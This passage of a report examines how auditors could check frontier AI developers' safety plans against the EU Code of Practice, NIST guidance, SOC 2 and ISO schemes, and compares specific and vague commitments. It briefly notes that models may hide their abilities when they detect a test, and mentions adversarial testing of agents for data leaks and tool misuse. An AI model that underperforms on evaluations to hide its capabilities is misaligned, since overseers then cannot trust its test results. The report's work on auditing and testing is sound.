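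Measure 6.1 is firmer because it sets a minimum. A company must set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders and outside groups not working for a state. A company that prepared only for lone hackers would not meet this minimum. The glossary describes such an outside group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company.

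The company must also consider "other expected threat actors", and it has more freedom in deciding who those are. One signatory may pay for much stronger defenses because it expects a foreign intelligence service to try to steal its model, while another may decide that such an attempt is unlikely. An auditor who disagreed would again be arguing about a judgment.

After stating the goal, the Code lists specific protections under Measure 6.2, including multi-factor authentication, a registry of every device and location where the company stores model weights, and a check at least every six months on who can access them. A company may substitute another protection that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the change in its report to the AI Office. An auditor can easily establish that a company neither adopted a listed protection nor justified a substitute, but judging whether a substitute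 works takes a security expert.

A company doesn't have to apply any of these security measures to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

### What a company can fail under the Code

Some requirements don't depend on the company's own plan at all:

- After learning that its model was involved in a serious incident, a company normally has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.
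- It must give the AI Office its unredacted plan within five business days of approving it.
- It must have qualified outside evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company searched early and couldn't appoint anyone qualified.
- It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation in its report on the model.

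Most of these requirements concern promptness and disclosure, but the Code also covers the quality of testing. Evaluators must try at least as hard to draw out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it would, and the tests must include open-ended exploration. A company that relied on a single multiple-choice biology test would not meet these requirements, even if its own plan asked for nothing more.

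Signatories must also review their plans at least every 12 months once a model is on the market. The Code divides this review into "framework adequacy" and "framework adherence", which roughly match an auditor's separate judgments of adequacy and conformity. The company does the review itself, although the Code provides for outside assurance "as appropriate". An auditor with access to the review could learn whether the company's staff thought the plan was good enough.

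The interpretation of the finished text is still developing. In October 2026 the European Commission's digital department published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for risk. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, where clarification is most needed, and provides a detailed checklist. Similar work on Measure 4.1 would help auditors more, but it would be harder to write, because other safety-critical industries have long practice in assigning job roles but none in setting thresholds for dangerous AI abilities.

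### NIST's guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and applies to any organization and any kind of AI. It groups its advice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Most entries describe a result, such as having evaluated and documented a system's security, so a one-page memo and a six-month study could both count. NIST deliberately left each organization to decide how much risk to tolerate, so the framework doesn't give auditors the risk limit they would need to judge adequacy.

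NIST added a *Generative AI Profile* in July 2024. It covers twelve risks, including easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and lists more than 200 suggested actions. Organizations choose the actions that suit them, so skipping one is not a violation.

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* is closer to what a frontier developer's plan covers. NIST's second public draft, issued in January 2025, has seven objectives, including anticipating misuse, preventing theft of the model and measuring the risk before release. An auditor could take good questions from it, such as whether the company tested its safeguards against people trying to get around them. But the objectives are recommendations, and the developer still sets the level of risk it will accept.

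The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the NIST unit known until June 2025 as the US AI Safety Institute, tests models and works on testing methods. In January 2026 it released draft practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models, and in February announced an initiative on standards for AI agents. Better testing practice could help an auditor spot a badly run evaluation, but it wouldn't settle what a company should do about an alarming result.

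When a company writes in its plan that it "aligns with" NIST guidance, it is very hard for an auditor to show that it doesn't. The auditor should ask which actions from the guidance the company adopted and look for evidence of each.

### The Frontier Model Forum's reports

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025 it published a series of technical reports on plans for managing frontier risk, including *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* and *Third-Party Assessments for Frontier AI Frameworks*. The reports describe practices and considerations for developers but set no binding rules that a company could violate.

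Reports from the largest developers' own association may still be useful evidence. The Illinois act and the EU Code both refer to industry best practice, and these reports are a good place to look for it. A company would also find it awkward to dismiss a practice that its own association recommends. The weakness is that the companies being audited help decide what counts as good practice. An auditor can use the reports to show that a company is behind its competitors, but not that the competitors are careful enough.

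| Document | What it covers | Status | Can a company fail it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management for providers of high-risk AI systems | In force since October 2026 | Yes, on procedures |
| Other JTC 21 standards requested for the AI Act | Risk management, cybersecurity, human oversight and other duties for high-risk systems | In development | Not yet |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | The most advanced general-purpose models | Final since July 2025 | Yes, on reporting, testing and basic security; much less clearly on acceptable risk |
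| NIST *AI Risk Management Framework* and *Generative AI Profile* | Any AI; generative AI | Published in 2023 and 2024 | No |
| NIST guidance on misuse | Foundation models that could help cause serious harm | Second public draft in January 2025 | No |
| Frontier Model Forum reports | Developers' plans for frontier risk | Series published in 2025 | No |

### Why standards lag behind the models

The most basic problem is measurement, because a good standard records a method already known to work, and for the most serious AI risks there often isn't one. The Code requires evaluations to have "external validity", meaning that results must fairly indicate how the model behaves outside the test. This is very hard to establish for biological weapons, since nobody can ethically run the real event to check the test's prediction. Models may also hide their abilities when they detect a test. The Code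 instructs evaluators to minimize that risk but can't prescribe a sure way to do so.

Experts can agree on how to document a test long before they agree on what score is safe. This is probably part of why the first European standard to arrive was about quality management. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, also covers how organizations manage AI, and the Commission found that even its goals and definitions didn't match what the AI Act requires.

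Models and company plans also change faster than committees can write standards. EN 18286 took a little over three years from the Commission's request to adoption. In roughly the same period, Anthropic went from the first version of its plan to version 3.4. The Code took only nine months, but developers have since released models much stronger than OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which its lead drafters gave as examples of the most advanced models. The drafters foresaw this problem and asked the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and to allow emergency updates in rare cases.

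Reaching consensus takes time as well. People from industry, academia and civil society join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies, and its drafts go out for public consultation. Wide participation helps catch mistakes and makes it harder for a few companies to write the rules for themselves. But participants find it much harder to agree on a specific limit that would force one of them to delay a product than on a duty to keep records.

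In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up their work by asking for a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards would be available by the end of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A smaller group can work faster, but outsiders have less chance to see and influence what it decides. In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how the AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

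The European standards process hasn't begun for frontier models. If the Commission requested standards in January 2027 and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the first one would arrive in 2030, two years after the Illinois audit duty begins. EU legislators responded to missing standards by postponing the rules for high-risk systems, but they let enforcement of the duties on the most advanced models go ahead with only the Code as a guide. Illinois also chose to go ahead without standards, so its auditors will have to start from the developers' own plans.

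## How SOC 2 and ISO audits handle rules the client writes

Auditors in other fields already check companies against rules that the companies partly wrote. In two especially common schemes, SOC 2 and certification to ISO management system standards, an outside body sets some of the rules and the client writes the rest. The American accounting profession runs SOC 2, while companies worldwide use the ISO standards. A business that stores other companies' data often has a SOC 2 report, an ISO certification or both, because customers ask for them before signing a contract.

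### What SOC 2 fixes and what the company writes

In a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) examination, a licensed accountant assesses a company's controls over an information system. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the fixed part, a set of "trust services criteria". AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) has 33 criteria that apply to security and more for the other four subjects in its title. Most are one sentence long, and they cover matters such as board oversight, risk assessment, system access and incident response. One requires a company to restrict physical access to its facilities to authorized personnel "to meet the entity's objectives".

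The client's own rules enter a SOC 2 examination through the entity's objectives, which are to keep its commitments to customers and to meet the system requirements that follow from them. The commitments appear in contracts, service agreements and public statements such as privacy notices. So two companies can both meet the criterion on physical access even if one promised its customers guards and fingerprint readers and the other promised a locked door.

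The company also chooses its controls and writes a description of its system, which becomes part of the report. The description has to follow a separate set of AICPA criteria. The AICPA proposed an update to these criteria in November 2026, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026).

Under each criterion the AICPA lists "points of focus", which are characteristics that a good control often has. An auditor doesn't have to assess every one. This lets the AICPA update its advice without changing the criteria, as it did in 2022 when it revised many points of focus (Colby, 2023, *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*).

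The auditor then gives an opinion on whether the description is fair and whether the controls are suitably designed, meaning that they would give reasonable assurance of meeting the company's commitments if staff operated them properly. Suppose a company promises that only authorized staff can read customer data, but its only control is a yearly reminder email. Even if the email goes out on time every year, the auditor should find the design unsuitable. A SOC 2 auditor therefore goes beyond checking conformity and judges whether the controls are adequate for the company's promises.

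The auditor doesn't assess whether the company's promises are good enough for its customers. For availability, the AICPA states that the objective "does not, in itself, set a minimum acceptable performance level". A company that promised to keep its service running 90 percent of the time could be offline for more than a month each year and still keep that promise.

A less common examination, SOC for Cybersecurity, comes closer to judging the promises. It covers a company's whole security program, and management sets the objectives. The AICPA compares the auditor's responsibility to that in SOC 1, which examines controls relevant to financial reporting. A SOC 1 auditor must determine whether the company's stated control objectives are "reasonable in the circumstances". An auditor with that duty could reject an absurdly weak objective even without an outside number to compare it with, but the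 Illinois act doesn't give its auditors that duty.

### How an auditor tests a control

A Type 1 report covers the description and the design of the controls as of a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated effectively over a period, commonly three to twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and their results.

A company's control might be to close departing employees' accounts within one business day. The auditor first gets a list of everyone who left during the period and checks that it is complete, since the company could otherwise leave out cases where it missed the deadline. If 140 people left, the auditor might pick 25 and compare each departure date with the system's record of when the account closed.

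If two of the accounts stayed open for a week, the auditor reports an exception of two in 25 and then assesses how much it mattered. If nobody used the two accounts and a separate weekly review of access caught both, the auditor may conclude that the company still met the criterion and give a clean opinion, but the exception remains in the report for customers to read. If no other control made up for the failure, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which is favorable except on the matter named. The auditor gives an adverse opinion when failures undermine the whole system, and may decline to give any opinion when they can't get enough evidence.

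Auditors could use the same method on a frontier developer's plan. It would be easier in one respect, because a developer releases few enough models in a year that an auditor could check every release instead of a sample. For the first Illinois audits, an auditor who starts in January 2028 would have no past period to test and could at first offer little more than a Type 1 report.

### What a company can leave out of a SOC 2 report

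The company chooses which of its systems the examination covers. It also chooses among the five categories, and many companies choose security alone. The company is normally examined against every criterion in the categories it chooses, so it can't skip only the inconvenient ones. It can also exclude a supplier's controls, such as those of the firm that hosts its servers, if the report discloses the exclusion.

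Because of these choices, an AI developer could have a clean report on the service its customers use even though the audit never covered the cluster where it trains unreleased models. Desai warns that customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement when major risks fall outside the scope.

A SOC 2 report wouldn't by itself satisfy the Illinois act either. According to the AICPA, accountants generally don't use the trust services criteria to report on compliance with laws. The profession has a separate standard for compliance attestation, and an accounting firm hired for an Illinois audit would more naturally work under that. It then wouldn't apply the SOC 2 criteria, including those on risk assessment and design, unless it used them when assessing internal controls.

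### How ISO management system standards work

ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers the management of AI. Both set requirements for a "management system", the policies, responsibilities and routines through which a company handles a type of risk. The company goes through these steps:

1. It decides which parts of its business the system covers.
2. It sets risk criteria, including how much risk it is willing to accept.
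3. It assesses its risks against those criteria and chooses controls for the ones it won't accept.
4. It compares its controls with a reference list in the standard, to check that it hasn't overlooked anything. The list has 93 controls in ISO/IEC 27001 and 38 in ISO/IEC 42001.
5. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it needs, justifies them and gives a reason for each control on the reference list that it left out.
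6. It runs the system, audits itself, has senior managers review the results and corrects what went wrong.

The company has great freedom in the second step, so a bank and a photo-sharing app can accept very different levels of risk and both hold the certificate. The fifth step limits that freedom a little, because a company that leaves out a common control has to justify the omission in a document the auditor reads. No US state requires this of frontier developers. If one did, a developer that never hired outside experts to attack its safeguards would have to explain why, whereas today it can leave the subject vague.

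ISO/IEC 42001 also requires a company to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society. But the standard applies to any organization that provides or uses AI, including a shop with a chatbot, and it doesn't list dangerous capabilities or set limits on them.

### Certifiers, and who checks them

ISO publishes standards but leaves certification to separate companies, called certification bodies, which audit clients in two stages. In the first stage, the auditor reads the client's documents and decides whether the client is ready for the second. In the second, the auditor interviews staff and examines records to check whether the client works the way its documents describe.

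A failure to meet a requirement is called a nonconformity. A minor one might be a single missed review, and the company can normally get its certificate once the certifier accepts its plan for correcting the lapse. A major one, such as never having done a risk assessment, casts doubt on whether the system works, and the company must fix it before getting the certificate. The certificate lasts three years, during which the certifier can suspend or withdraw it. The certifier checks part of the system in a surveillance visit at least once a year and does a fuller audit before renewing the certificate.

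Outsiders learn less from an ISO certificate than customers learn from a SOC 2 Type 2 report. The SOC 2 report lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions found, though companies usually share it only under a confidentiality agreement. The ISO certificate is a short document giving the company's name, the standard and the scope, and a reader can't tell from it whether the auditor found twenty minor nonconformities or none.

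Clients pay their certifiers, so somebody has to check the certifiers. Accreditation bodies do this by reviewing certifiers' files and watching their auditors at work. BSI, a British certifier, holds accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from ANAB in the United States, RvA in the Netherlands and UKAS in the United Kingdom. Accreditation is generally voluntary, so a company can buy a certificate from a certifier that nobody has checked. Careful customers therefore look for the accreditation body's mark. American accountants have a similar system of state licenses, ethics rules and periodic reviews by other firms.

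Accreditation bodies judge certifiers of all management systems against a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC (2025) added a standard specific to AI, ISO/IEC 42006, in July 2025. It sets requirements for auditors' impartiality and technical competence, and has a mandatory annex on how much time an audit should take. Without such a rule, clients could shop around for the shortest audit. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) explains that the extra competence requirements are there because this certification market is new.

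ISO/IEC 42006 addresses part of the complaint that nobody can tell a good AI auditor from a bad one. But according to IEC (2025), it is for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001, so an Illinois auditor doesn't have to meet it. And although it makes certifiers more competent, it doesn't make ISO/IEC 42001 any more demanding.

### A 90-day patch deadline under both schemes

Suppose a company that stores medical records for hospitals has a policy of installing every security patch within 90 days, however serious the flaw. It followed the policy last year, when its slowest patch took 84 days. But most security specialists would call the policy poor, because attackers often start exploiting a published flaw within days.

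A SOC 2 auditor would start by asking for a list of all patches released during the period and checking when some of them were installed on the company's servers. This would catch a company that failed to patch a third of its machines. If the patches were installed by the deadline the company set, the auditor has no exception to report and has to ask whether the control is suitably designed.

The AICPA criteria don't specify a number of days. One point of focus refers to fixing deficiencies found in vulnerability scans "on a timely basis". Another calls for a process to implement patches "in a timely manner", as reproduced in Cloudaware's *CC8.1-14 Manages Patch Changes*. BDO's *Navigating Changes to the SOC 2 Guide* lists this second point among the 2022 updates. The auditor could argue that 90 days isn't timely, but the company could answer that points of focus are only guidance.

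The auditor has a stronger argument if the company's contracts with the hospitals contain a relevant promise. If the company promised to patch flaws within 30 days, a 90-day policy can't meet that promise. If it promised only to protect records from unauthorized access, the auditor can argue that leaving a known, actively exploited flaw open for 84 days breaks the promise. The company might reply that its firewalls and monitoring make up for the delay. The auditor would then have to test whether they do, and two competent auditors could reach different conclusions.

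An ISO/IEC 27001 auditor would ask why the company chose 90 days. The standard's reference control on technical vulnerabilities calls for "appropriate measures", again without a number, so the company's risk assessment should explain the deadline. If the company rated the theft of medical records as unacceptable and then gave the most dangerous flaws the same 90 days as trivial ones, its controls don't follow from its own criteria, and the auditor can raise a nonconformity. But if managers considered the danger, wrote down that they accepted it and reviewed the decision every year, the auditor has much less to object to.

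| Possible objection | SOC 2 auditor | ISO/IEC 27001 auditor |
|---|---|---|
| The company missed some servers | Yes, as an exception | Yes, as a nonconformity |
| A contract promises faster patching | Yes, because the control can't meet the commitment | Yes, because the system must take account of contractual duties |
| Nobody can explain why the deadline is 90 days | Possibly, under the criteria on risk assessment | Yes, because controls must follow from the risk assessment |
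| The company considered the danger and accepted too much of it | Only if the result breaks a commitment | Only by arguing that the measures aren't appropriate |
| 90 days is longer than a fixed limit | No, since the criteria contain no limit | No, since the standard contains no limit |

PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, requires companies that handle card data to install critical patches within one month. A SOC 2 or ISO auditor can cite that deadline as a sign of what careful companies do. An auditor who thought a frontier AI plan's bioweapons threshold was too high would have no comparable figure to cite.

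### Whether certified companies perform better

Environmental certification offers some of the best evidence on whether this kind of audit improves companies' behavior, because regulators keep their own records of which factories break pollution rules. The environmental standard, ISO 14001, works like ISO/IEC 27001 and lets each company set its own targets. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, 2005) examined about 3,700 US facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with government regulations.

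Factories chose whether to join, so some of the difference could reflect better managers, although the researchers tried to correct for this statistically. The result is encouraging for process standards, but the researchers measured whether certification helped factories meet limits set by law. The study doesn't show whether certification would have helped if each factory had also written its own pollution law, which is closer to the position of a frontier developer.

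*Quality Management and Job Quality* (David Levine and Michael Toffel, 2010) compared companies that adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard, with matched companies that hadn't, in a sample of nearly 1,000 California companies. It found that adopters were far more likely to survive and that their sales and employment grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Sales are an imperfect measure of quality, since a certificate can win customers whether or not the product improves.

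Certification can also attract untrustworthy companies. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011), by Benjamin Edelman, compared website privacy seals with independent data on which sites were unsafe. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Edelman argued that TRUSTe checked little, so its seal was easy to get and appealed most to sites that had trouble earning trust in other ways. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission charged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly rechecks it promised, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

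Similar studies are hard to do for SOC 2 because the reports are confidential and companies often don't disclose breaches. Research on other schemes suggests that a certificate's value depends heavily on how much effort the auditor puts into checking. That is worrying for a new market like frontier AI auditing, where customers can't yet tell which auditors check carefully.

### Allegations of SOC 2 reports without real testing

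In March 2026, an anonymous group of former customers accused Delve, a startup that sells SOC 2 compliance software, of faking audits. DeepDelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that the company produced false evidence and wrote conclusions that audit firms simply signed. The group worked from a leaked spreadsheet with links to draft reports. Corporate Compliance Insights reported that, by the group's count, 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical.

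Delve disputes the allegations. Inc. reports that the company attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. According to Development Corporate, Delve describes itself as an automation platform whose clients get their audits from independent, accredited firms. Templates could explain much of the repeated text, since thousands of small software companies have similar systems and controls. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* relays another allegation, that the drafts already contained test results and conclusions before the clients had submitted any evidence. Templates explain this less well, because nobody can honestly record a test's result before doing the test. The accusers are anonymous, and the allegations remain unproven.

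Other accountants worry about the same pressures without accusing anyone of fraud. According to the Journal of Accountancy, they warn that the push for "fast and easy" SOC work in high volume may reduce quality and objectivity. The AICPA has since given the accountants who review other firms' work guidance on the risks in SOC 2 engagements.

SOC 2 has detailed criteria, licensed auditors and peer review, but a customer who receives a report still can't easily tell whether anyone did the tests. Frontier AI audits will have fewer of these protections. But there will be far fewer clients, and each will get much more public attention, so a copied report should be easier to notice.

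### How AI companies use these schemes

Anthropic announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, issued by Schellman, the firm Desai runs. Amazon's cloud business had announced one two months earlier, covering four named AI services. Such a certificate is evidence that a company has assigned responsibility for AI risks, assesses them and corrects its mistakes. It doesn't show that a particular model is safe to release, because the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

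In October 2026 the AICPA also published draft SOC 2 criteria with new points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation and the poisoning of training data (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). If approved, the criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after December 31, 2027, one day before the Illinois audit duty begins. They would help an auditor assess whether a company protects its AI systems from tampering, but would be less useful for judging what a model could help its users do. If the AICPA keeps its present approach, auditors won't have to assess every point of focus.

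Another new scheme includes tests of AI systems themselves. The AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies and insures AI agents, announced it jointly on October 19, 2026. They describe it as the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). An accountant leads a single engagement that combines a SOC 2 report with certification to AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, and the partners expect a full launch in early 2027, according to Scytale's *The Latest SOC 2 Revisions and What They Mean for Your Business*.

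AIUC-1 adds live attacks on the agent, such as attempts to make it leak data or misuse its tools. Fieldguide, which makes AI agents for audit firms, holds a SOC 2 Type 2 report and certificates for ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) describes thousands of adversarial scenarios, with new tests at least every quarter. Quarterly tests have a decent chance of catching an agent that became unsafe after an update, which a yearly audit of documents would miss.

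The roles in AIUC-1 overlap more than in SOC 2 or accredited ISO certification. By Schellman's account, AIUC first helps the client close gaps and then runs the technical tests itself. An outside assessor such as Schellman then performs the audit. AIUC also issues the certificate and accredits the auditors. An accredited ISO certifier may not advise a client on its management system and then certify that system. AIUC still has a reason to test agents properly, since a company that insures agents loses money when a certified agent causes damage. That reason is weaker for catastrophes, because an insurer pays only up to the policy limit.

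AIUC-1 does little to address catastrophic risk. One of its controls requires companies to "implement or document guardrails" against catastrophic misuse, in the wording of CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. The phrase sets no level of protection, and "or document" could let a company pass by describing weak guardrails. The standard is mainly for businesses that deploy agents, and their customers worry more about leaked data than about pathogens.

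### How much of the fixed layer frontier AI has

In both SOC 2 and ISO certification, the client makes its choices within rules it can't change. Some of these rules govern the auditor. Others list what the client must address, require its controls to fit its promises or its risk assessment, and require it to justify any omissions.

SB 53 and the Illinois act require every frontier AI developer's plan to cover ten subjects, which serve roughly the same purpose as the trust services criteria do for a company's controls. The state laws are stricter than SOC 2 in one respect, because a developer that breaks its own plan can face a fine, while a company with a qualified SOC 2 opinion mostly faces difficult questions from customers.

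The rules are less developed on whether a developer's safeguards are suitably designed to achieve the goals in its plan. The Illinois act doesn't require anyone to assess this, though the EU Code of Practice comes closer by requiring justifications from signatories. The rules on auditors are also incomplete, because nobody inspects the Illinois auditors' work and California's schemes have not started.

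Frontier AI also lacks the customer pressure found in the older schemes. SOC 2 can let a company write its own promises partly because a hospital that dislikes a 90-day patch deadline can demand a shorter one or choose another supplier. Most of the people a catastrophe would harm have no contract with the developer and never negotiated its thresholds. Unless a legislature or regulator sets minimum requirements, the developer can make weak promises without losing sales.

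If the developer agrees, an auditor can borrow from SOC 2 and ISO audits without waiting for a new law. The auditor could give an opinion on whether the safeguards are suitably designed to meet the plan's stated goals, and include a table of tests and exceptions like the one in a SOC 2 Type 2 report. The developer could also write a statement of applicability covering the EU Code's safety chapter, with a reason for every measure it doesn't follow.

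## Testing whether a plan is specific enough to audit

Before giving an opinion, an accountant has to check that the criteria are good enough to support one. Parts of a frontier developer's plan will usually fail this check, because the plan also explains the company's thinking to the public, and much of that explanation contains no specific commitments. An auditor can find these parts by reading the plan one commitment at a time.

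### Professional tests for criteria

When US accountants report on something other than financial statements, they follow attestation standards, which require suitable criteria to be relevant, objective, measurable and complete. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's equivalent, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), requires them to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable.

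The two lists are closer than they look. The American standard-setters used ISAE 3000 as the foundation for their main sections, according to Journal of Accountancy. ICAEW, a British professional body for accountants, describes reliable criteria as ones that let similarly qualified practitioners reach reasonably consistent results, which is close to the American idea of measurability. Neutral criteria are free from bias, as objective ones are. Only understandability has no direct counterpart on the American list. The failures in this table are invented:

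| Test | What the auditor asks | A plan that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Will the conclusion help readers make a decision? | It commits the company only to holding a safety meeting every quarter. |
| Completeness | Do the criteria include every factor that could change the conclusion? | It covers testing and security but not who may approve a release. |
| Measurability (US) or reliability (ISAE 3000) | Would another qualified auditor reach much the same result? | It promises "robust safeguards" and doesn't define them. |
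| Objectivity (US) or neutrality (ISAE 3000) | Are the criteria free from bias? | It lets the company count only the tests that its model passed. |
| Understandability (ISAE 3000) | Will readers get a clear conclusion? | It states its thresholds in internal code names. |

US accountants also need criteria that are available, according to CPA Exam Coach's study aid *Attestation Engagement Reports A20-238x*. A redacted plan can fail this condition. If the company blacks out a threshold, the public may learn that the model stayed below it without knowing what the threshold was.

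Criteria from a recognized standards body are presumed suitable, according to Ciferi's *What are criteria (in assurance)?*, a glossary for auditors. Criteria that a company wrote for itself are not, so the auditor of a frontier developer has to justify using them. According to the glossary, auditors often just write one sentence declaring the criteria suitable. The audit file should instead record which characteristics of the criteria the auditor assessed and the evidence for each judgment. *SAAEPS 1* (2018), a guide from South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, covers a similar task for auditors of sustainability reports.

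Whether a plan is specific enough also depends on what the auditor wants to conclude. If a plan requires only a multiple-choice biology quiz, an auditor can give an opinion on whether the developer followed it, but the plan leaves out too much for an opinion on whether it is adequate.

### What the auditor does when criteria fail

Under ISAE 3000, the criteria must be suitable before an auditor accepts the work. If they aren't, the auditor can ask for a rewrite, narrow the scope or refuse, but may not accept the work as it stands and mention the problem afterwards.

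Rewriting a vague commitment is usually best if there is time before the audit period starts. The auditor can point out that "promptly" sets no deadline, but the company should choose the deadline itself, since an auditor who drafted the clause would later be checking their own work. The new wording applies only from the day the company adopts it, so if the company adds a 48-hour deadline in June, the auditor still has to judge its conduct in March against "promptly".

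If the company won't rewrite the plan, the auditor can give an opinion on the specific commitments alone and list the excluded ones beside it. The completeness test limits how much the auditor can exclude. Leaving out a vague clause about staff training may do little harm, but leaving out every clause about releasing models could badly mislead readers, even if the opinion is accurate about everything else.

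At that point the auditor should refuse to give an opinion, but could still produce a useful "agreed-upon procedures" report under AICPA standards. In this kind of report, the auditor carries out specified checks and reports the findings without an overall conclusion. For example, the auditor could compare each model's release date with the date of its safety tests. Such a report probably wouldn't satisfy the Illinois act, which requires the auditor to state whether the company substantially complied.

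### Splitting and sorting the plan

The auditor first has to establish which document is the plan. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and uses separate documents where the law requires something more or different, so an auditor checking legal compliance would need those too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is the company's legally required plan in California and the public summary of its plan for the EU. It refers readers to the older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) for more detail on how the company governs releases. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting that older document, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Google DeepMind's newest plan is version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

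The auditor can then go through the plan in four steps:

1. Split every sentence into single commitments.
2. For each commitment, write down who must act, what they must do, what triggers the duty, when it is due and what record it should leave.
3. Sort the commitment as checkable from records, checkable by judgment against a benchmark that the plan states, or uncheckable.
4. Have a second auditor sort the same list independently, and look again at every commitment on which the two disagree.

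The last step tests reliability and takes little effort. Two qualified people who can't agree on whether a clause is checkable are unlikely to agree on whether the company kept it.

Splitting a plan's sentences into separate promises matters because companies often put firm and vague promises in the same sentence. Anthropic promises that when an employee reports a possible breach of the policy, it will investigate promptly, take appropriate corrective action if the report is substantiated, and document its findings. The auditor can check from records whether the company documented its findings, but "promptly" has no deadline and the plan doesn't define "appropriate". In the next sentence the company promises the board quarterly updates on such reports, which is easy to check.

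The table applies the second and third steps to one strong and one weak clause from each company.

| Clause | Who acts | Trigger | Deadline | Record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | The company | The previous report | Six months | The published reports | Checkable from records |
| Anthropic: "delay AI development and deployment as needed" | The company | A highly capable model, plus either clear evidence of a lead over competitors or strong evidence that those competitors have contained catastrophic risk | None | None named | Uncheckable |
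| OpenAI: publish material changes to the plan in a changelog | The company, with its legal staff overseeing updates | A material update | 30 days | The changelog | Checkable from records |
| OpenAI: "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts" | The company | None | None | None named | Uncheckable |
| Google DeepMind: assess a new frontier model's critical capabilities | The company | The model's first external deployment | Before that deployment | The assessment | Checkable from records |
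| Google DeepMind: accept security below the recommended level if "we otherwise assess" it as adequate | Not named | A model reaches a critical capability level | None | None named | Uncheckable |

### Commitments that records can settle

All three companies make promises that an auditor could check in an afternoon. Anthropic must share the unredacted version of each Risk Report, its regular public account of the dangers its models pose, with at least 200 employees, so the auditor can ask for the distribution list. OpenAI must assess its framework at least every 12 months. OpenAI also says it has SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification, and the auditor can read the audit reports and the certificate to see which systems they cover.

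Even strong clauses can have exceptions. A footnote in Google DeepMind's plan lets the company skip the capability assessment for a low-risk deployment, such as a trial with a few trusted testers, if "the appropriate governance function" accepts the risk. The auditor therefore needs a list of every outside deployment, however small, and a record of the approval for each exemption. The plan doesn't say which person or committee this function is, so the auditor also has to find out who had the authority to approve exemptions.

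A deadline is weak if the plan leaves open when the countdown starts. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already publicly analyzed. If researchers suspected this in March but managers reached their determination in May, publication in early June would be on time. The auditor can look for earlier emails and test results, but the clause sets no deadline for the determination itself. OpenAI's changelog has a similar weakness because the 30-day rule covers only material updates.

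Anthropic commissions an outside review of its main procedural commitments about once a year. It says the review focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the review covers roughly the commitments that can be checked against records. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a GovAI paper, argues that such reviews can improve compliance and reassure outsiders. It also warns of cost, security risks and damage to the reviewed company's reputation, though it expects practices from other industries to reduce these problems.

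### Commitments that need judgment

Two auditors may still disagree when a plan states a benchmark, but they will be applying the same one. Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report that covers highly capable models and is "significantly redacted". It defines a significantly redacted report as one that leaves out information a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important in evaluating the risk. An auditor with access to both the public and unredacted versions could show them to a few researchers and ask whether the public one was enough to assess the company's conclusions.

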